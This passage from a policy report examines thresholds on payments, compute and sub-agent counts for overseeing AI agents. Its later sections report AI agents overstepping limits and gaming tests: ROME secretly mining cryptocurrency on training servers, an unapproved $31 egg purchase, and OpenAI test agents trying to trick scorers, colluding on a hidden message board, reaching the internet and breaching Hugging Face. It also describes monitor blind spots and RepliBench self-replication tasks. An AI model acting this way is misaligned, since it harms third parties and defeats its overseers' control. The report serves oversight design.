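Debts need to be counted separately, because a loan increases what an agent can lose without increasing its net worth. If the trading agent held $80,000 of cryptocurrency and owed $60,000, it would lose all $20,000 of its own money if the price fell by 25 per cent. Without the loan, it would lose only a quarter of its own money. Agents are already moving into trading and lending. *Coinbase pushes further into AI payments with new MCP for Base network* (Roberts, 2026) describes a tool that connects services such as Claude to the Base network for both purposes.

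Approvals can create a similar commitment. On many blockchains, an agent can approve another party to draw up to a set amount from its wallet later. Circle counts the full approved amount towards the wallet's limits when the agent submits the approval. This is sensible because it records what could leave the wallet. But Circle does this only for requests that pass through its own systems, and someone who already holds an approval can use it elsewhere without a check.

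### Caps that users set on their own agents

Companies that give agents access to money already use several of these measures. Coinbase, a large cryptocurrency exchange, opened its service for AI agents in June 2026 and announced limits called Agent Controls on 11 November, according to PYMNTS's *Coinbase Gives Customers More Control Over Agentic Trades* (2026). A customer can cap the size of each trade and the total traded in 24 hours. According to the trade publication The Paypers, a third control, auto-stop, halts the agent once the portfolio has lost more than a chosen percentage, such as 5 per cent, and trading resumes only when the customer switches it back on. Coinbase also plans to let customers choose which kinds of product an agent may trade.

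Coinbase enforces the limits on its own servers, and an agent cannot change them without the customer's password and a second proof of identity. Other safeguards depend on the agent's cooperation. *The Next Wave Arrives* (Quick, Colter and colleagues, 2025) reports that OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent to refuse bank transfers and that its purchases need the user's approval. An earlier OpenAI agent, Operator, had similar safeguards, but it spent $31 on a dozen eggs for a Washington Post journalist without asking him first.

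The limits have gaps, most of them deliberate. According to Coinbase, they do not apply when an agent closes a position, presumably because blocking a sale could trap the customer in a falling investment. Conversions and transfers between the customer's own portfolios are also exempt. Coinbase values each order when the agent submits it and leaves out fees, so a purchase at the market price can cost more than the limit. An agent can also look up its current limits, which helps it plan but would also help a hijacked agent keep each order just below them.

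Coinbase has a separate limit for x402 payments, which lets an agent spend up to 5 USDC per payment on financial data from approved providers. The data buyer's $4 purchases would all fall within it, and settled payments are irreversible. Coinbase says other account controls may apply, but warns customers that telling the agent to stay within a research budget does not make the server enforce one.

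All these limits block orders rather than flag them for review. When an order exceeds a limit, Coinbase refuses it and tells the agent how much of the limit remains, but no reviewer asks why the agent wanted to trade so much or what would happen if it failed. The customer sets the limits and bears the risk, so how well they protect the customer's money depends on how carefully the customer chose them. They do not protect anyone else the agent's trading might harm, as Knight's failure harmed other investors.

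Because customers set the limits, the defaults matter a great deal. If a Coinbase customer sets no limits, the agent's orders have no cap. Circle lets customers cap spending per payment, day, week and month, and applies a default cap of 100 USDC a month to those who set none. That default would have stopped the data buyer after 25 payments, less than two minutes into its day.

Caps could still be useful to an outside overseer. If an agent has a daily limit of $1 million, Coinbase knows before the first trade roughly how much the agent could trade in a day. Coinbase could send for review every agent with a limit above some level, and every agent with a large balance and no limit. The threshold would then apply to what an agent can do, and it would require no new monitoring. Coinbase can already see the accounts. The Block's *Coinbase for Agents sets up dedicated accounts for AI bots to trade*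 quotes a Coinbase employee, Murr, on the aim of giving each agent an isolated subaccount. Coinbase also runs agents' payments through its ordinary transaction monitoring, where it could add such a flag.

### Watching agents from inside the payment system

An exchange can watch its own customers' agents. Denton, in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, a 2025 post on the Bank of England's staff blog Bank Underground, makes the case for using the payment system as a whole. (The post gives his view, not necessarily the Bank's.)

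He argues that an AI system with access to payments can hire people for jobs it cannot do, buy computing power or advertise, so controlling that access is a way to control the agent after its developer has released it. Payments are easier to control than most of what agents do. They come in countable units, and most pass through a few banks, card networks and messaging systems, which can observe and block them. Money-laundering laws and sanctions rules already require these firms to do both. If agents depend on the same firms, cutting off their payments could serve as an off switch.

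Denton suggests five tools:

- compulsory registration of wallets that agents control;
- tighter management of the software interfaces through which agents reach financial services;
- restrictions on what such a wallet can pay for, or caps on the number and value of its payments;
- flags on unusual activity by agents, with a procedure for passing cases upwards;
- powers, prepared in advance, to deny service to agents in high-risk situations.

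One advantage of the scheme is that governments could relax it if agents proved safer than feared. The restrictions would apply only to agents' wallets, so people would keep the financial freedom they have now.

A transaction threshold depends mostly on registration, because a bank cannot apply it to agents without knowing which accounts they control. An agent that uses its owner's card looks like its owner to the bank. The agent identifiers that Chan and colleagues propose would help banks identify agents. Denton's flags respond to unusual activity, so a bank would need a separate influence flag for agents whose activity is large but not unusual.

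A payment system would miss some failures even with all five tools. Denton uses the story of the eggs as a benign example of an agent exceeding its authority. The agent placed a $31 grocery order without the user's approval. No sensible threshold would flag that order, and a card network can't check whether the user approved it.

Cryptocurrency is a more serious difficulty because an agent could hold its own wallet and pay under a pseudonym, out of the banks' reach. Denton answers that, for now, most useful commerce, such as buying supplies and hiring workers, depends on regulated finance, and agents have to exchange cryptocurrency for ordinary money somewhere. He also expects even decentralised networks to develop hubs, such as exchanges and the issuers of digital dollars. But he accepts that oversight may eventually need new methods, such as decentralised forms of identity or compliance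 rules written into the payment software.

Events since then support both sides. The agent economy does have hubs, including Coinbase and Circle. Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, claimed in May 2026 that over 90 per cent of agents' stablecoin volume (payments in digital dollars such as USDC) ran on Base, the network his company built. He has an interest in the claim, and Base had only a tiny share of the dollars in Bitquery's broader count for August. Meanwhile, Circle advertises wallets that an agent can sign up for by itself.

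Monitoring the points where cryptocurrency is exchanged for ordinary money also gives an incomplete count. Suppose some agents buy $1,000 of USDC and pass the full amount among themselves 80 times. They have moved $80,000, but the exchange that sold them the USDC recorded only $1,000. That record may be good enough for limiting how much money agents can take from the ordinary economy, but it is a bad measure of how much business they do with one another. That business matters because if one agent fails, the others may be the first to suffer.

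### Thresholds for people

Regulators have used transaction thresholds on people for decades, and three American examples show how much the purpose of a threshold affects its level.

The best-known transaction threshold requires a US bank to report a customer's cash transactions to the Treasury when they exceed $10,000 in a business day. The report implies no suspicion, and the transaction goes ahead. Congress created the system in the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 to help investigators trace crime and tax evasion. It left the amount to the Treasury, which set it at $10,000 in 1972. Few people handled that much cash at the time. Fifty years later the threshold was the same, although consumer prices had risen about sevenfold, so the rule had come to cover transactions that were far less unusual. Members of Congress have repeatedly proposed raising it. A dollar threshold for agents could become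 outdated much sooner because their payments are growing so quickly, so whoever sets one should also set a date for revising it.

By contrast, under rules from 1996, a bank files a suspicious activity report when a transaction of at least $5,000 gives it reason to suspect a crime, and it must not tell the customer. The minimum spares banks from reporting trivial cases and doesn't require a report by itself, so it can be lower than the threshold for cash. For AI agents, the equivalent would be an anomaly flag that ignores very small sums. Even with a minimum, someone at the bank has to judge each case, and most automated alerts don't lead to a report.

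Influence flags most resemble the SEC's Rule 13h-1, which applies to large traders in US-listed shares and options. As adopted in 2011, the rule covers anyone whose trades reach 2 million shares or $20 million in a day, or 20 million shares or $200 million in a calendar month. Such a trader must register with the SEC, even if nobody suspects it of wrongdoing, and receives an identification number to give to its brokers, who keep records of its trades and supply them on request. Congress had authorised such a system in 1990, after regulators struggled to work out who had been trading in the 1987 stock market crash. The SEC needed thresholds that would cover traders large enough to affect the market but not ordinary investors.

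The monthly level is ten times the daily one, but a month has about 21 trading days, so a firm that trades $10 million every day qualifies within the month without ever reaching the daily level. A deployer could copy this design by setting a high daily threshold and a monthly one that is lower per day.

The amounts would be harder to copy. Crossing any of the three thresholds leads only to a report or a registration, whereas the flag that Chan and colleagues describe might pause the agent. A deployer can reasonably record every agent that moves $10,000 a day, but pausing all of them would interrupt much legitimate business. The rules also leave out much of what agents do with money. The data buyer would trigger neither a cash report nor a large-trader registration, because its $80,000 in USDC would not count as cash and it bought no shares.

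For agents in financial trading, Chan and colleagues suggest monitoring at least as strict as that for human traders. Speed is a reason to make it stricter. In 45 minutes, Knight built up unwanted positions more than 300 times the SEC's daily level for large traders. An identification number helps investigators find out who made the trades, but only after the money has been lost.

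## Counting compute

Compute is harder to count than money because the word covers several things. A developer uses compute to train the model behind an agent, and a deployer uses more each time the agent runs. The agent may also rent computers or start jobs on its principal's machines. Chan and colleagues do not say which of these would count toward their flag.

### Training, running and commanding

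Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. More training compute typically means a more capable model, as Egan and Heim (2023) point out in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. But the figure is the same for every copy of the model, so it can't distinguish an influential agent from an idle one.

Running compute, often called inference, is the computation the hardware performs while the agent reads and writes. It rises with the agent's activity, so it is a rough measure of influence, but it counts thinking as well as acting. An agent that works on a mathematical proof for a week may use more running compute than one that approves a bank's loans.

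Commanded compute is the hardware an agent rents from a cloud provider or directs on its principal's behalf. It is a resource, like money in the bank, that the agent could use to train another model, run copies of itself or mine cryptocurrency. It can be large even when running compute is tiny, because an agent needs to write only a few thousand words of code to start a job on 400 accelerators, the specialised chips that do most AI work.

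### Why training thresholds do not carry over

Two well-known laws already contain compute thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. California's SB 53 regulates developers of models whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 operations. Both thresholds would be far too high for the compute an agent uses while running, although a deployer could count that compute in the same unit.

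A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token it performs roughly two operations, a multiplication and an addition, per active parameter. (The active parameters are the numbers inside the model that it uses for that token.) Mistral Large 4, a model from October 2026, has 49 billion active parameters, which gives:

operations per token = 2 × 49 billion = 9.8 × 10^10

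tokens to reach the EU figure = 10^25 / (9.8 × 10^10) ≈ 10^14

At an assumed 100 tokens a second, one agent would take about 32,000 years to process that many tokens. A fleet of 30,000 agents would take about 13 months, and nearly 11 years to reach the Californian figure, but it could do a great deal of damage within hours.

This estimate counts only the tokens that the agents write, but reading files, web pages and messages also takes compute. If each agent read 20 new tokens for every token it wrote, the fleet would pass 10^25 operations in about 19 days. Anyone who sets a threshold on running compute therefore has to say whether the threshold includes reading.

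A threshold on the compute used to run an agent needs a rolling window, as a threshold on payments does. Lowering a threshold on total compute would not be enough. The total is a meaningful measure for training because training ends, but an agent can run indefinitely, so even a trivial one will eventually cross any threshold on its lifetime total.

The laws also differ in purpose, because lawmakers used training compute as a proxy for a model's capability, not for the influence of any one agent built on it.

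### Units for running and commanded compute

Suppose a company owns a cluster of 1,000 accelerators, each of which costs it $3 an hour, and has three agents.

The research agent trains models for the company's scientists. Its budget is 10,000 accelerator-hours a day (one accelerator-hour is one chip running for an hour), and it keeps 400 accelerators busy all day. The support agent answers customers' questions. It uses a model that an outside provider runs for $2 per million tokens, and its budget is $5,000 a day. The test agent had permission to use one accelerator for two hours to check some code, but it took 16 and kept them for 24 hours.

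| In 24 hours | Research agent | Support agent | Test agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 2 million | 2 billion | 2 million |
| Accelerator-hours | 9,600 | about 540, on the provider's hardware | 384 |
| Cost | about $28,800 | $4,000 | about $1,150 |
| Share of the company's cluster | 40% | 0% | 1.6% |
| Use relative to approved budget | 96% | 80% | 19,200% |

(The 540 hours assume a model like Mistral Large 4 on chips that can perform 10^15 operations a second but achieve a tenth of that.)

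Tokens are the natural unit for measuring the compute used to run an agent, because the model provider already counts them for billing and the deployer can see the count. But a token threshold flags the support agent and doesn't count the 400 accelerators the research agent controls. Tokens from different models can also take different amounts of compute, since a model with a tenth of the active parameters needs about a tenth of the operations per token.

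Accelerator-hours suit commanded compute. Cloud providers bill by the hour, so, as Egan and Heim observe, they can estimate a customer's total operations without looking at the customer's data:

operations = number of chips × seconds × top speed × share of top speed achieved

If the research agent's chips achieve 40 per cent of 10^15 operations a second, its day's work comes to about 1.4 × 10^22 operations. The provider has to guess the 40 per cent, so for a threshold on agents it is simpler to count hours on a named type of chip. The type matters because a new chip may be several times faster than an old one.

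A cloud provider knows how many hours of compute it has sold but often not what the customer did with them. Training a model and running one can both take a lot of compute, and some providers sell "confidential" services designed so that they can't see the customer's data. Egan and Heim suggest that the type of cluster and how its chips are connected offer some clues to the purpose, but the provider couldn't tell from these whether a person or an agent placed the order. To address this, Chan and colleagues suggest attaching an agent identifier to any request for compute above a certain amount. They also suggest that a deployer could log the compute used so far to run each agent, to help decide whether to limit the agent's lifetime.

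Measuring compute by its cost puts tokens and accelerator-hours on one scale, and when an agent rents compute, both the buyer and the seller can see the cost. An overseer who also counts transactions must avoid counting the rent twice. But when an agent uses machines that its principal already owns, no payment takes place. The test agent's $1,150, for example, is an internal cost that would not appear in bank records.

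The operator of a cluster can see each agent's share of it. This share helps in judging how much other users would lose if an agent took more than it should, but it is a poor measure of how much compute the agent uses. Sixteen accelerators are 1.6 per cent of this company's cluster but might be all that a small laboratory has. In a cluster of 100,000, a 1 per cent share is 1,000 accelerators.

Only the comparison with the approved budget identifies the test agent. A cloud provider can't make this comparison because it doesn't know what the company approved. Like the definition of power-seeking that Azarm and colleagues use, the comparison also measures excess rather than influence. The research agent stays within its budget, but a fault in its code could waste 25 times as much compute as the test agent took.

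A deployer probably needs to track tokens and accelerator-hours, each over a rolling window, to find influential agents, and to compare usage with the budget to find agents that have exceeded their permission. These measures would all miss an idle agent with credentials to start 1,000 accelerators. Cloud accounts usually have a quota for how many chips they can run at once, and a threshold on that quota would flag the agent before it had used any.

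### Tests of whether agents can obtain compute

So far, the agents have had compute because someone gave it to them. An agent that could rent its own compute would be harder to monitor, because the deployer might not know about the extra machines.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests for this ability with a benchmark, RepliBench. It covers the steps a model would need to take to copy itself across the internet: obtaining its own weights (the numbers that make up the model), obtaining compute, copying itself onto that compute and staying there. The tasks include buying compute from a cloud provider and passing the identity checks that financial services require.

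AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, gives results over time for 11 of RepliBench's 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time. By summer 2025, two models had passed 60 per cent. The leading models did best at obtaining compute and money, and struggled more with copying themselves onto new machines and keeping access to them.

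AISI considers models unlikely to succeed at this in the real world. The tasks are simplified, and a real attempt would require completing several steps in a row undetected. If a model had a 60 per cent chance of completing each of four independent steps, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time.

That is reassuring about self-replication but less so about compute, because an agent that rents a cluster still controls it even if it fails to copy itself there. The results are also more than a year old, and newer models are considerably more capable, so 60 per cent is probably too low for the best agents now. However, RepliBench tests whether a model can do these things, not whether it would try without instructions.

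### The ROME case

ROME is an open-source agent that writes and runs code. *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by its developers, reports that the agent took compute without instructions while practising tasks on their servers in Alibaba's cloud.

Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations coming from the training servers. Some of the traffic looked like cryptocurrency mining, and some was trying to reach parts of the internal network. The developers first treated this as an ordinary security incident, such as a badly configured network or an outside attacker. But the violations recurred at irregular times across several training runs. The developers then compared the firewall's timestamps with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was using tools and running code.

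They concluded that ROME had diverted accelerators from training to mining. Nobody had asked it to mine, and its tasks did not require mining. The developers attribute the behaviour to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward, and call it an instrumental side effect of the agent's use of tools. The logs are stronger evidence that ROME started the activity than that this explanation is correct. The developers are also the only source for the account. According to Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026), neither they nor Alibaba immediately responded to requests for comment. The developers later tightened the model's restrictions and changed its training.

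A threshold on accelerator-hours would probably have missed this. The developers had already set the chips aside for training, so using some of them for mining need not have changed the number of hours billed. A monitor for unusually busy chips might have missed it too. In the developers' training system, demand for accelerators peaks after each model update and then falls while a few slow attempts finish, so a chip that was mining could have looked like one still working on a task.

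Comparing compute use with the approved budget could in principle have detected the mining, since the approved amount of mining was zero. But this requires knowing which program is using each chip, not just how many chips are in use. The firewall didn't need that information because it reacted to traffic that broke a security rule.

The developers' account of the incident doesn't give the number of accelerators or how long the mining lasted, so it doesn't help set a threshold. It does give a reason to monitor compute during training as well as after release.

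### Identity checks by cloud providers

If an agent rents compute outside its deployer's systems, the cloud provider may be the only one able to notice. Egan and Heim propose that the US government require such providers to know their customers, as banks must.

Under this scheme, a provider adds up each customer's chip-hours and converts them into operations. As the total approaches a threshold, the provider finds out who owns and runs the customer, checks the answers against government registers and asks what the compute is for. The provider keeps records, and it reports customers that fit a high-risk profile, such as those that ask for far more compute than developers of leading models normally use. It can also cut off a customer at any time, while a company that sells chips can't take them back.

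The threshold would be about the amount of compute used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million. Only a handful of customers would reach it, which would keep the burden low. But the scheme concerns the development of powerful models and does not cover the compute used to run them. In a footnote, Egan and Heim consider an AI agent that seeks compute for itself, as a computer worm might, and suggest that providers should make sure every customer is a legitimate legal entity. Their threshold is much too high to catch such an agent early. An agent that rented 16 accelerators at $3 an hour each would take about 119 years to spend $50 million.

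A lower threshold would require identity checks on many more customers, but an agent may be able to pass them, since identity checks are among the tasks in RepliBench. More often, the agent will be using the account of a real company, which will pass the check. ROME's developers, for example, could have proved who they were at any time. An identity check lets an overseer know whom to call about a flagged agent, but it doesn't measure the agent's influence.

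In January 2024, the US Department of Commerce proposed a rule that would have required cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers, as Executive Order 13984 had called for (Justia, 2024). The checks would have applied to foreign customers' accounts in general, not only those that used a lot of compute. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who might be training large models that could help with cyberattacks.

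Civil-liberties groups objected to the proposal on privacy grounds, including CDT in *Department of Commerce “Know Your AI Customer Rule” Must Protect Privacy*. The Cato Institute's *A Presumption of Privacy for Ordinary AI Use* argues more broadly against identity checks for AI services. The proposal seems to have stalled. AGORA's database entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a copy from March 2025, still lists it as proposed and not enacted. By then President Trump had revoked the other executive order behind it, which had called for the reports on AI training.

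In November 2026 the department issued a different rule, effective immediately, to stop companies based in China and certain other countries from renting large amounts of American computing power abroad. According to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to give such companies access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This unit combines a chip's top speed with the precision of its arithmetic. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s.

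The rule's unit is the amount of computing power a customer can access at one time, whether or not the customer uses it. That unit would suit agents, although the rule is not about them.

The rule also covers intermediaries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that suppliers and data centres may need to know their customers' customers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), if a data centre refuses to provide information about its customers, the rule presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. A cloud provider faces the same difficulty when a deployer rents its hardware and lets thousands of users run agents on it, because the provider knows who the deployer is but not who the users are.

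Model providers can check identities too. In April 2026 Anthropic began asking some Claude users for a government-issued photo ID and a live selfie, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Rolls Out Government ID & Live Selfie KYC Verification For Claude* (2026). Anthropic can link a verified user to the tokens their agents use, but not to accelerators those agents rent from other companies.

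Some designers want agents to be able to avoid such intermediaries. *The Agent Economy* (2026) proposes a market in which owners of accelerators list their capacity and prices on a blockchain, and agents rent that capacity with cryptocurrency they have earned. One stated aim is to free agents from cloud providers that require a human's means of payment. The market is only a proposal. If someone built it, overseers might still be able to see how much compute each wallet had paid for, but they would no longer have a provider that could identify who was behind the wallet.

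### Thresholds that go out of date

Critics of compute thresholds argue that any fixed number soon becomes obsolete because developers keep finding ways to do the same work with less compute. AISI notes that the cost of developing a model with a given capability has fallen quickly. A training threshold that covers every dangerous model today may therefore miss an equally dangerous one in a few years.

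The same objection applies to thresholds for agents. If the compute needed for a given amount of work halves every h months, an agent that stays just below a fixed threshold can do more and more:

work possible after m months = work possible today × 2^(m/h)

If h is 12, which is only an assumption, the agent can do twice as much work after one year and eight times as much after three. The threshold should therefore fall over time.

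But there are also reasons to raise the threshold. As deployers give agents more work, more ordinary agents will cross a fixed threshold, and reviewers will spend more time on them. Egan and Heim similarly expected growing compute use in training to bring more developers under their scheme. They add that a higher threshold could become appropriate if society gets better at managing the risks. The same threshold can thus become both too high to catch some dangerous agents and too low to keep the reviewers' workload manageable, and changing it will make one of these problems worse.

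The objection has less force against some units. A comparison with the approved budget stays current as long as someone sets a sensible budget for each task. Share of a cluster also adjusts automatically, but it can hide growth. If a cluster grows tenfold, an agent that keeps a 1 per cent share has ten times as many chips. Efficiency gains in AI models hardly matter if the worry is that an agent will mine cryptocurrency, because they don't make mining easier.

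The usual reply is to revise the threshold regularly, and Egan and Heim recommend that government and industry do so together. This is a good answer for a deployer, which can change its own thresholds at any time, but it is less convincing for governments. Executive Order 13984 was issued in January 2021. According to the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS, 2024), the department asked for comments that September but did not publish a proposed rule until January 2024. The rule was still a proposal in March 2025, more than four years after the order. If the compute needed for a given job halved every year, a threshold set at the time of the order would by then have allowed about 16 times as much work.

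Legislators can reduce the delay by keeping the threshold out of the main rule. Kelley Drye's *Commerce Proposes KYC and Other Cybersecurity Requirements on Cloud Services* describes how the 2024 proposal would have put the technical conditions for its AI reports in separate interpretive rules, which the Commerce Department would update as technology advanced. The EU AI Act lets the European Commission amend its threshold without passing a new act, and SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates to its definitions every year.

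How often a compute threshold needs revising depends on how much error the overseer will accept. If the compute needed for a job halves every year, an agent can do 50 per cent more work within the same threshold after about seven months, so an overseer who will accept no more than that has to revise the threshold about every seven months.

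## Counting sub-agents

An agent that uses very little compute can still have a lot of influence if it directs hundreds of other agents. Chan and colleagues therefore propose flagging agents that run a large number of sub-agents. The count depends on which agents run which others, so it can miss agents that act together without being one another's sub-agents, as hundreds of OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026.

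### How an agent starts other agents

The simplest way for an agent to create sub-agents is to call copies of itself. An agent that has to check 40 documents can send 40 requests to the model it runs on, each with one document and some instructions. Each request opens a separate session with its own memory. An agent can also start specialised sub-agents, which have different instructions or tools, or run on a cheaper model. It could also train a new model and run agents on that. The new model might behave in ways that nobody has tested, even if the original model passed every test.

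Each sub-agent adds a point of failure. If 300 sub-agents each have an independent 1 per cent chance of making a serious mistake, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 95 per cent

An agent may catch its sub-agents' mistakes, but it often sees only a summary of their work. *Agent Swarm* describes a product from Moonshot AI, the Chinese developer of the Kimi models, in which one main agent directs many sub-agents. Each sub-agent keeps its own notes and reports only its key conclusions. This keeps the main agent's memory from filling up, but an overseer who reads only the main agent's record will miss most of what happened.

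Sub-agents also make it harder to stop an agent. Switching off the first agent doesn't necessarily stop the others, because each may be running in its own session. If sub-agents can start further agents, they can replace any that a person shuts down. New models are even harder to shut down, because a model can remain in storage while no agent is using it. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI believed by 23 July that it had shut down all work with the family of models most involved. Six days later it found and shut down another version.

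### Measures of sub-agent activity

An overseer could count an agent's direct sub-agents, all its descendants (its sub-agents, their sub-agents and so on), the agents running at once, or the levels of delegation. It could also measure how fast new agents start and check which permissions agents pass down.

Four hypothetical agents show how much depends on the choice. The search agent starts 300 sub-agents, each of which looks up one fact on the public web. The planning agent divides a software project among ten sub-agents, each of which divides its part among ten more, and those do the same. The relay agent sends reminders, but a fault makes it start a replacement after a minute and shut itself down, and each replacement does the same. The finance agent starts a single sub-agent and gives it the password to an account holding $50 million.

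| In 24 hours | Search agent | Planning agent | Relay agent | Finance agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sub-agents | 300 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| All descendants | 300 | 1,110 | 1,440 | 1 |
| Most agents running at once | 301 | 1,111 | 1 | 2 |
| Most agents started in a minute | about 90 | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |
| Levels of delegation | 1 | 3 | 1,440 | 1 |
| Permission passed down | Read web pages | Edit the company's code | Send reminders | Spend $50 million |

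(The planning agent's rate assumes that each agent takes a minute to start its ten.)

Each of the four agents comes first on at least one row, so no single measure would find them all.

A limit of ten direct sub-agents sounds strict, and the planning agent and all its descendants obey it. The total is still

1 + 10 + 100 + 1,000 = 1,111 agents, including the first

If each agent starts b sub-agents and there are d levels below the first agent, the total number of agents is (b^(d+1) − 1)/(b − 1). With ten sub-agents each, a fourth level would raise the planning agent's total from 1,111 to 11,111. A limit per agent therefore restricts the total only if the deployer also limits the depth. With the depth fixed at three levels, halving the limit from ten sub-agents to five reduces the total from 1,111 to 156.

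It is safer to count all descendants and attribute them to the first agent. This requires a record of which agent started which. At least some software keeps such a record. Moonshot's swarm software has a registry that lists each agent's parent, according to *Step 3 · Runtime & operations*, part of an unofficial course on the software.

A count of descendants needs a rolling window, as counts of payments and compute do. The number of agents running at once measures exposure more closely, because it shows how many could act on a fault before anyone stopped them. But it misses the relay agent, which never has more than one agent running at a time.

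The faster an agent creates sub-agents, the less time a reviewer has to respond. The same course reports that Moonshot's software starts five sub-agents immediately and then one more every 0.7 seconds. At that rate, starting 300 sub-agents takes about three and a half minutes. The search agent's rate in the table assumes the same pattern.

The number of agents can grow much faster if the new agents start others. If each agent starts another every ten minutes, the total doubles every ten minutes. Starting from one agent, there are 128 after 70 minutes, which passes a review threshold of 100. A reviewer who takes an hour to respond will find 8,192. A deployer therefore needs a cap on the total as well as a threshold for review.

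Depth matters because agents can drop instructions when they pass on tasks. For example, a user might tell the planning agent not to touch the live database. If each agent has a 5 per cent chance of leaving this out when it passes on a task, about 143 of the 1,000 agents on the third level would be working without the restriction.

The finance agent can be identified only from the permissions that agents pass down to their sub-agents. These permissions also determine how much the sub-agents add to an agent's influence. If the planning agent may spend $1,000 a day and gives every descendant the same allowance, the group can spend $1.11 million a day. If each agent must instead fund its sub-agents from its own allowance, the group can still spend only $1,000 a day.

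### Ordinary work that uses many agents

Moonshot AI launched its swarm product in January 2026. The company's *Kimi Introduces Agent Swarm* gives a maximum of 100 sub-agents for Kimi K2.5, the model at the time. In April the company raised the maximum to 300 at once, with up to 4,000 steps between them. A threshold of more than 100 sub-agents would not have flagged any use of the product in January, but by the end of April it could have flagged routine searches.

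In one of Moonshot's examples, all 300 sub-agents are used to find the three leading YouTube creators in each of 100 video categories. In another, 20 sub-agents rewrite a science-fiction novel in 20 literary styles. Neither task gives the agents much power.

The number of sub-agents also depends on how the company built the product. The main agent decides how to divide the task, and Moonshot trained it partly by rewarding it for getting work done in parallel. A single agent could do the YouTube search, though Moonshot says it would take about 4.5 times as long. Using sub-agents would lead to a flag, even though a single agent would produce the same list.

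Large deployers run far more agents than this. In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed that its main internal platform had about 30,000 agents working at once on research and engineering in August, as Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The figure covers every agent on the platform, not the sub-agents of one agent. But if a regulator set a threshold of 1,000 agents running at once for each company, Anthropic would always be above it, and a reviewer could not tell from the flag whether anything had changed.

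Anthropic relies on checking what the agents do. An automated monitor screens every action before the agent carries it out. In August, it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, a second system examines the agents' records afterwards and picks out roughly 100,000 a week for more automated review. About 50 cases a week reach a person. The company says its monitoring should also catch behaviour that develops gradually across several agents.

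These are the company's own figures, although Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* promises to let outside evaluators monitor such numbers.

One way to flag less ordinary work is to count only sub-agents that can change something, for example by spending money, sending messages or editing files. The search agent's count would fall from 300 to zero, while the finance agent's single sub-agent would still count. This is sensible, but it works only if agents can do no more than their permissions allow. The agents that attacked Hugging Face reached the internet even though OpenAI had meant to keep them off it altogether.

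### The Hugging Face incident

On 8 July 2026 OpenAI began running a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym on tens of thousands of agents. Each agent had its own task and closed-off environment, and OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure what the models could do. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, who work for METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from advanced AI. They spent six days at OpenAI examining the agents' records.

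Some of the tasks were impossible. Agents given these tasks often looked for a way to trick the automated scorer, and while doing so they noticed traces of other agents in a shared store of software packages. One agent left a message there on the evening of 8 July, and more than 50 agents joined the exchange within a few hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files.

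The agents soon started joint projects to make their cheating look legitimate to the scorer, though the check they were trying to get past probably did not exist. Some of them looked for clues in Hugging Face's systems, and on 11 July they broke in. By that afternoon about 700 agents were taking part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents active on the message board in that period joined quickly. In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their tasks, but they joined to help the group's research and because they were generally inclined to help other agents.

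Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The other model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for roughly 5 per cent, according to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the full investigation.

The research model had trained while agents were already leaving one another messages, so it may have learned the habit then. OpenAI's staff had seen signs of this weeks before the attack.

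| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Left notes for one another during training | An internal team saw some of this around 26 May |
| 26 June–4 July | Took control of the package store and overloaded it | After an alert on 27 June, staff found the message board but let the test continue |
| 5–7 July | Lost access when OpenAI took the store offline | Staff repaired the store and resumed testing on 7 July |
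| 8–10 July | Set up a new message board and found a way onto the internet | OpenAI did not detect this until later |
| 11–13 July | Attacked Hugging Face | Hugging Face disclosed a breach on 16 July |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | An alert led OpenAI to connect its agents with the breach on 20 July |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing and failing to act on several warnings. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response. It says that in early July its incident leaders did not grasp the message board's significance, even though on-call staff had come across it a week earlier.

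The numbers are approximate. Wijk and colleagues did not have every message, and they had so much material that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable.

### Counting agents in contact

A threshold on sub-agents per parent would almost certainly have missed the incident, because OpenAI had launched the 1,200 agents separately and joining the message board would not have added to any agent's sub-agent count. This is an inference from the two accounts, not a finding of either investigation.

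Thirteen days after the break-in, Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) quoted a question about whether "the top-level agent" had known about the hacking or had lost control of its sub-agents' values. The question presupposes a tree of agents with one at the top, which was a natural assumption before either account was available.

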